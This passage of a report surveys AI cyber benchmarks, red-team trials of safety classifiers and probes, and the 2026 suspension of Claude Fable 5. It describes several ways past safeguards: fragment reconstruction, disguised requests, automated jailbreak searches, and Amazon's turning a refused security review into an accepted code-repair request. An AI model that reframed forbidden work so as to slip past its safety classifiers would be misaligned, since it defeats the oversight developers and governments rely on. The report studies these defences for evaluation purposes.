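| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |

In the relation, P(fix given found) cannot exceed 1, so P(find) is at least as large as P(fix). These scores therefore give a minimum rate of discovery. Claude Opus 5.5 must have found at least 67.1% of the flaws on a typical attempt, unless it removed some by general tidying without recognising them. It may have found considerably more that it failed to repair completely. Between them, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon repaired 226 of the 250 flaws at least once. On a different test of finding and patching,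 Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), the top score in early November was 80.36%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if a safety filter blocked it, so the scores reflect what the services permitted as well as what the models could do. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of its attempts, so filters could have blocked at most 35.8% of them. Most of this work was therefore permitted. That is good for defenders, but a developer cannot offer this kind of repair and also block discovery, because the repaired code differs from the original where the flaws were.

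Moonshot cut material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which may have hurt the model's ability to repair flaws more than its ability to exploit them. In Moonshot's own test of exploitation, the model trailed DeepSeek's by 4.7 percentage points, but here it trails by 12.3 and ranks tenth of eleven. It is equally possible that DeepSeek's model is better at repair. Only a score for the version of Kimi trained without the cuts could show which explanation is right.

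### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Even if a repair reveals a flaw, an attacker still has to exploit it. EVMbench considers this easier than finding the flaw. Hints raised the exploit rate from about 65% to 96%, and the paper concludes that discovery was the main obstacle to both attack and repair.

Peng and colleagues disagree, based on 22 thefts from real smart contracts after mid-February 2026, too late to be in the training data of any model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a valid result. But when five agents each spent up to six hours trying to reproduce the 22 attacks, all 110 attempts failed. The agents either read code for hours without settling on a plan or could not link the steps needed for a profitable attack.

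Memorisation could explain part of the difference from EVMbench, and harder tasks could explain the rest. The agents in the new test had no hints and worked on a copy of the real blockchain, including all the other contracts the target depended on. The experiment therefore does not show how often these agents would have succeeded if shown the flaw first.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) includes this missing condition for other kinds of software. It gave agents 898 known vulnerabilities, each with a description and an input that triggered it, and asked for exploits that took control of the target. In the main runs, the services' safety filters were switched off under vetted access programmes. With a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). When the researchers repeated the successful cases with standard protections enabled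 in the target software, the totals fell to 45 and 21.

In the spring of 2026, a model that knew about a flaw usually still could not build a serious attack with it. The gap between knowing about a flaw and exploiting it has probably narrowed since then, judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in Moonshot's exploitation test, but that test used different tasks, which may have been easier.

Agents in ExploitGym also found flaws they had not been asked to look for. GPT-5.5 took control of the target in 210 cases, and in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it was given. Sometimes it came across a more useful flaw while studying the first.

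### What blocking every exploit attempt shows

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, and the filters blocked every attempt. In 88.2% of cases, they stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent made an average of 4.4 requests to the model and did not get past initial exploration.

This is strong evidence that the filters recognised a plain request for an exploit, but weak evidence of how they would handle a reformulated task, because the researchers used the benchmark's standard instructions, which openly asked for an attack. They did not present the same flaws to the filtered model as repairs, comparisons or unfinished programs. Both a filter that reacted only to the word "exploit" and one that understood every form of the task could have scored 100%. The researchers also did not test how much legitimate work the filters would let through.

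This result therefore does not cover requests to repair code, the kind at issue in Amazon's report on Fable 5. The type of task may have mattered, since the provider blocked none of GPT-5.5's runs in *MobileCybench*, which tested how well agents find flaws. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different targets and instructions, and OpenAI may have changed its filters between them. A proper test would send the same filtered service several types of task based on the same flaws, along with matched requests from defenders.

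### What a published patch discloses

Restrictions on diffing face a problem that long predates language models. Developers fix a flaw by changing the code that contains it, so the difference between the old and new versions points to the flaw. The classic demonstration is *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), by David Brumley and colleagues, which showed that software could derive some exploits from such a comparison.

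The median program in Shi and colleagues' benchmark has 613,227 lines of code and the median fix changes seven, so a patch greatly narrows the search for the flaw. ExploitGym includes a patch with each vulnerability because it reveals the underlying cause, but by default withholds it from the agent to keep the task realistic.

Patches differ in how much they reveal about a flaw. Some contain unrelated changes, and one that only stops a crash may show where the program failed but not why. Shi and colleagues also saw agents repair the same cause in a different place from the developers. Still, a patch gives an attacker far less code to study than the whole program, whether it comes from a company or an AI model has just written it for a user.

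If a user supplies two published versions of a program, ordinary software can list the changed lines in seconds, and the model can add an explanation of why they matter. Defenders need that explanation to decide how urgently to install an update and whether it will disrupt their systems, but an attacker could use it too.

The flaw remains useful to attackers for as long as some users run the old version. *Aftershock* (2026) measured a median delay of 21.5 days before public fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, reached the affected monthly branches of Android's kernel, and 181 days before they reached Google's Pixel phones. The Pixel figure rests on only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Security specialists call this delay the patch gap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI research on vulnerabilities, cites an October 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI titled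 "Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap". *Aftershock* measured how much time attackers have, but not how much they need. If AI models shorten the time attackers need, faster updates protect users whichever model an attacker chooses, while a restriction on diffing protects them only from people who use the restricted service.

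## Red-team trials of safety classifiers

OpenAI's filters stopped every attempt in *ExploitGym*, but the agents asked openly for an attack. A red-team trial is a harder test of a safeguard, because the developer pays people to get past it however they can. Testers may reword a request, turn it into a different task or spread it over a long conversation.

### How a trial works

Anthropic's later trials follow the one that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers invited 405 people to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on nearly all the questions. This was their main concern because an amateur would need correct help at many separate steps.

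To grade the answers, the researchers first put each question to a model without safeguards. A language model turned the results into a rubric, a checklist of details, and counted how many each tester's answer contained. An answer passed if it contained at least half as many of these details as the unguarded model's answer. A pass does not establish capability gain, because the rubric does not compare the answer with what a library or another tool would provide.

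In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody succeeded on more than six. One tester seemed to have succeeded on all ten, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

This prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version, which raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the earlier prototype.

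### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

The 2025 design used one classifier to read the request and another to read only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this design was weak against requests that had the model reconstruct a question from scattered fragments. An answer can also look harmless by itself when its meaning depends on the request. If Ben asks whether he needs a warm coat for his surprise trip, only a reader who has seen his question can tell that the reply "Yes, the thick one" reveals something about the city.

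An exchange classifier evaluates the request and the answer together. It first checks the request, as an ordinary input classifier does. While the model generates its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of text together with everything before it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's first version used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of input and output classifiers, because a larger model had to process every answer.

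A two-stage cascade like OpenAI's saves compute by running a small classifier on all traffic and a large one only on what the small one escalates. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block requests itself. In Anthropic's version, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about a tenth of the traffic. The cascade therefore needed about 43% of the compute required to run the large classifier on everything (1/3 + 1/10).

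The saving has a price, since the large classifier never sees what the small one misses:

P(blocked) = P(small classifier escalates) × P(large classifier blocks, given escalation)

If each stage caught 95% of the harmful exchanges that reached it, the cascade would catch about 90%.

The final system replaced the small classifier with a probe, a detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity. As the model processes each token, it computes a long series of numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, *w*, and adds the results to a constant, *b*:

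*z* = *b* + Σ *wᵢaᵢ*

The probe then converts the total, *z*, into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 0 means 50% and a total of 3 means about 95%. The probe adds very little computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

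Each label used to train a probe applies to a whole exchange. A letter that ends in a threat may open like any other letter, so a probe trained on the label alone would learn to flag ordinary openings. The researchers therefore concentrated the training on the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not cause an answer to be flagged.

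When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the large classifier's, weighted 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the large classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let a probe block anything alone.

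### Thirteen failures against two

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems with human testers, this time using eight questions. They counted a serious failure when a single attack worked on more than five questions, and the table calls an attack universal if it worked on all eight. The table gives computing use relative to the 2025 design.

| System | Queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Refusals in production |
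|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Per query, the exchange classifier failed less than half as often as the 2025 design, but it failed only twice, so its true failure rate is uncertain. If failures occur at random at a steady rate, two in 226,000 queries give a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 32 failures per million queries. The interval for the 2025 design is 10 to 32.

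It is also possible to calculate how often luck alone would produce such a gap. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries in the two trials. If the systems were equally strong, each of the 15 failures had a 24.5% chance of falling on the exchange classifier, and the probability that two or fewer did is:

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

If there were no real difference between the systems, a result this favourable would therefore still occur about one time in four. By the same method, the exchange classifier's true failure rate could be anywhere from one-twentieth of the old rate to twice the old rate.

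The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. All three classify whole exchanges, and together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. A gap that large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in 22.

Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one tester may send thousands while working on a single idea, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the trials for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their rubrics and raised the top reward to $35,000. Some of these changes should have made testers more effective, so the later systems may be somewhat better than their figures suggest.

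The zeros in the table need the same caution. At the 2025 design's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, the two-stage trial would have produced about 3.3 and the final trial about 1.1. The probability of finding none would be about 4% and 32%, respectively. The zero was therefore stronger evidence for the two-stage cascade than for the final system, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. They report no such finding for the final system, which was tested for 1,736 hours.

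Anthropic measured the effect on users by running the final system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those escalated. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but their own implementation of the 2025 design refused 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the new architecture.

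An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of blocked queries among a few users. If 1% of queries concerned chemistry or biology and every flag fell on them, users in those fields would have one query in 20 blocked.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much a disguise degrades the model's answers. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard but harmless four-option science questions, using two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the answer. Correcting for guesses, as with the unlearning tests, makes the loss in accuracy clearer.

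| Condition | Score | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| First disguise | 32.3% | 9.7% |
| Second disguise | 49% | 32.0% |

One disguise lowered the model's corrected score by about 85% and the other by about half. The researchers find this difference worrying because attackers can look for the disguise that lowers the score least.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's performance. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak at first succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.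 Developers therefore need safeguards that stop jailbreaks, because they cannot assume that a jailbroken model will perform worse.

### Government tests and system cards

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has repeatedly broken cyber safeguards that developers considered strong. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final fix, according to *GPT-5.5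 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, reports a similar result. Over several rounds, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired the system. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, and some let the model complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. Testers often needed only hours to find one, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

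In the same card, OpenAI gives results for its monitor, which uses classifiers and a reasoning model to check conversations. On a deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. GPT-5.6's own refusals are a separate layer of protection.

The institute had made less progress against Claude Fable 5 by the model's launch in June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its cyber safeguards combine a probe with a second classifier, much like the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably complete long tasks. Testing was still under way,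 and the institute warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models.

Anthropic's own trials of Fable 5 had gone better. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task but no universal one. The public testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 under similar safeguards, while a separate private competition covered Fable itself. Participants could use other tools, provided the tested model did "all of the key intellectual work". *GPT-Red* has a similar rule against counting superficial changes to material the attacker already had.

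Anthropic also ran automated attacks on Fable 5, which could take up to 400 turns per task and go back a step after a block. These attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic ones.

In another test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The flag came after 27 turns on average. A classifier can therefore flag nearly every attempt and still let a good deal of work through first.

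The results for newer models are more favourable, though OpenAI's account of its latest safeguards, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes no test by the institute. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour without reducing the model's ability, and found none. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them.

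Astra also refuses more on its own, without the external classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the older score was bound to be low. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker.

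SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, covers a classifier that Anthropic retrained at the June launch, after Amazon's report on code repair, and had changed since. The company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. It kept a wide safety margin because the model was more capable, but expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

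### Why the results differ

The domain is part of the explanation. The trials in *Constitutional Classifiers++* asked for written answers about weapons, a subject that few ordinary users approach closely. In cybersecurity, permitted and forbidden tasks can involve the same code, so a classifier has more difficulty telling them apart. OpenAI's monitor did worse in cybersecurity than in biology, which fits this explanation, though the two sets of examples may not have been equally difficult.

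Cyber tasks also take many turns, which helps the defender. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards 95% of the time on any one turn will get past them on 50 turns in a row only about 8% of the time, if the turns are independent. This may be why the institute's testers could get single answers from Fable 5 long before they could get it to complete whole tasks. The same calculation makes their success with long tasks on GPT-5.6 more serious, since those jailbreaks must have worked on nearly every turn or let the testers recover from blocks.

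Testers differ in skill, as the two-stage cascade showed, and in the access the developer gives them. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave the institute versions of its models without some guardrails and switched off individual protections on request.

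Such feedback can save a lot of work. A lock with two dials of 100 numbers has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, finding the combination takes at most 200 tries. A jailbreak that the institute finds in six hours might take an outsider far longer. But criminals can work for months, and once one finds a method, others can copy it without special access.

The four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 could read the monitor's reasoning. For Astra, OpenAI says only that the firms received feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Astra's clean result may therefore reflect better safeguards, less informative access or both.

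The tests also differ in what counts as success. An attack in Anthropic's weapons trials could succeed on only six of the eight questions and still count as a serious failure of the safeguards. The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every query. For Astra, a jailbreak counted only if the model could still do the work afterwards, so an attack like the first disguise in the GPQA test might not have qualified.

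Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks is stricter still. Besides capability gain, it scores how many kinds of task a jailbreak works on, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others could discover the method. "Critical" is the highest of five levels, so the statement about Fable 5.1 does not rule out jailbreaks at the lower levels. Definitions were already in dispute when Fable 5 launched. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

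Published information links hardly any of these failures to a change of task. Cunningham and colleagues identify reconstruction as a weakness of the 2025 design but do not report how many of its 13 serious failures involved it. OpenAI names the subjects of the institute's jailbreaks but does not describe their form. It lists fragmented workflows among the threats to Astra but gives no separate result for them. Developers have good reason to keep successful attack methods secret, but they could publish how many attacks succeeded through completion, repair or reconstruction without describing any of them. Under current reporting, a trial with no successful attacks may mean that the classifier recognises a forbidden task in every form, or that few testers tried changing the task.

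## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a code-repair request

Amazon researchers, working outside any bounty or government trial, found that Claude Fable 5 would repair code after refusing to check it for security flaws. This is the best-known case of getting past a leading model's safeguards by changing the task. The US government's response left all users without the model for more than two weeks, while officials, security experts and Anthropic argued over whether the safeguards had failed.

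### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the new safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal". The cyber classifier covered offensive work in general, from reconnaissance and finding flaws to developing exploits. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, one outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

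Some early users complained instead that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report about its researchers getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

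Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but offering no details.

The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

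### What is public about Amazon's report

Amazon does not appear to have published the report. The public knows about its contents from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris wrote at the time that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

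Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that the model had to find the flaws to fix them. The two requests therefore required much of the same knowledge, as the benchmarks that combine discovery and repair suggest. Fable 5 may have memorized the published fixes for some of the open-source flaws, but it could not have memorized fixes for flaws the researchers had planted.

On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris's post does not mention this, and Anthropic's June 12 statement had described only the identification of a few minor, previously known flaws. The demonstration may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since one way to test a patch is to check whether an exploit still works, but neither account confirms this or rules it out.

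A single case is enough to show that a restriction can treat two requests about the same code differently, but not how often that happens. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says how many programs Amazon tested, how often Fable 5 refused or complied, or whether the refusals came from the model or from a classifier. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Amazon found a reliable way around the restriction or a few inconsistent decisions on borderline requests.

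### Why the government acted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the legal case in the letter that imposed the controls. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and invoked a power that, according to one export-control expert, the department had never used. Other experts doubted that export rules cover a model that customers use only remotely.

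That weekend, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account of the bypass. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

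In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's response to the warning more than the flaw. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true if Anthropic declined to take the model down within 90 minutes but was willing to work on a repair.

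Accounts also differ on how much the bypass exposed. Axios' sources described access to "portions" of the Mythos model that posed a threat, while Fox Business reported that the workaround had opened the model's full cyber abilities. Nothing Anthropic or Moussouris has disclosed about the report supports Fox Business' account.

The government has a serious argument even under the more modest description. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. If an ordinary repair request gets past those safeguards, how much of the underlying ability a user could reach this way matters more than how trivial the first examples are. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

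In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said the order had not needed review by other agencies. The government does not appear to have published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether it rested on more than Amazon's report.

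The technical finding may not explain the whole decision. Freifeld and Shepardson note that the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### Why defenders objected

Moussouris argues that Amazon's requests worked because they were defensive. People who protect software need a model to fix the flaws in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm that the fixes work. She wrote that this "is not a guardrail bypass" but the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders.

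Moussouris had seen a similar problem before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She served in the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, a reason for some caution, though she also sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. Her description of the two requests is the most specific available. Her conclusion that they were harmless is a judgment about defensive work in general, so other experts could assess it without seeing the report.

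Many of them agreed with her. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed by Sunday, June 14, and about 100 by the next day, including people from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos. The signatories argued that defenders were losing their best tools while Chinese models were advancing quickly. They also wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", since other models, some free to download, could review code the same way.

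Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report when they signed the letter. The letter is good evidence of how security professionals use AI, but much weaker evidence of what Amazon found. The signatories' claim about Mythos also conflicts with Anthropic's description of it as the most effective model. In *ExploitGym*, an earlier Mythos model clearly outperformed GPT-5.5, but not by enough to suggest a different class of ability.

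Whether Amazon found a jailbreak is a separate question from whether Anthropic should have complied at once. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz denies that there was any jailbreak but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and warned that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. In the following two weeks, it tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in the report. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

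Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had reached only into the safety margin, giving access to routine defensive work but exposing no ability unique to Mythos.

The comparison is convincing for the flaws in the report, because an attacker gains nothing by using Fable 5 for work that a small, old model can do. It tells us less about the technique, because Amazon chose flaws it already knew about. Testers have good reason to do this, since it lets them check the answers, but a test on easy flaws can't show whether a repair request would also work on harder ones. That would require testing whether Fable 5, with its safeguards on, also repaired flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's account describes no such test.

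Anthropic and the government differed less over the facts than over how to assess the bypass. Anthropic measured what it had produced, while the government worried about what it might produce next. The same evidence can support a low estimate of the harm done and still leave the possible harm uncertain.

### The return and the retrained classifier

On June 26, the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press noted that this did little to settle the deeper questions about using export controls to restrict AI models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the arrangement a "fragile truce".

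Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the government to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that specific technique over 99% of the time, and that anything the model reveals in the remaining cases is too vague to help an attacker.

In June, Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was wrong if taken literally, because Anthropic changed the classifier within weeks and the technique Amazon reported now almost always fails.

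But the 99% figure covers only one technique. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind it, or a result for other repair requests that would reveal the same flaws. CAISI, the government's own tester, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment concerns the whole system and does not independently confirm the 99% figure. It also applies equally to the safeguards that Amazon had got past.

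The second half of the prediction has held up better. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it has given no figure for the increase, so nobody can calculate how many ordinary repairs the classifier blocks for each suspicious one. The increase suggests that the classifier, which Anthropic trained in a hurry, can't cleanly separate the two kinds of repair, although a better one might.

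For simple flaws, blocking also achieves less than the figure suggests. Blocked requests go instead to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and produce the demonstration. For flaws of that difficulty, the classifier mostly determines which model answers, so defenders and attackers both lose less than they would from a flat refusal. The block matters for harder flaws, which the weaker model would miss.

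Amazon defends the safeguards in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, where Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud division, wrote that their most important objective was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic on the improvements, and Herzog judged that the result gave adversaries no significant new abilities. The post does not describe the June report, and an Amazon spokesperson had earlier declined to discuss the company's conversations with governments.

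Moussouris's claim is therefore too strong if it means that no classifier can stop a particular repair request. It is plausible if it means that no classifier can stop models from revealing flaws through repair without also obstructing defenders. To test this second reading, researchers would need a set of matched repairs, some that only help a defender and some that would give an attacker something new, and would measure how often each kind is blocked.

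### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was when they disagreed in June. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes, the first two for what an attacker gains and the last two for how quickly the technique could lead to real attacks.

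| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
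| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: none or informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

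In other cases, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak has no quick fix, when it is more dangerous combined with other known weaknesses, or when a single output is severe enough to demand a response.

Output that is often wrong reduces capability gain, because an attacker needs expertise to recognise the useful parts. Ease of weaponization is separate and depends on how much skill with language models a technique requires. A technique could require a practised prompter and still help expert attackers a great deal, or be simple to use and help only novices.

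Anthropic illustrates the scale with three hypothetical cases in which a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is then substantial, so the other three axes also count. A jailbreak that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, but assessors could still raise the final level because it revealed a new critical vulnerability in such widely used software.

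The third version is set today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is at CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in all three versions, and only the tools available to everyone else change.

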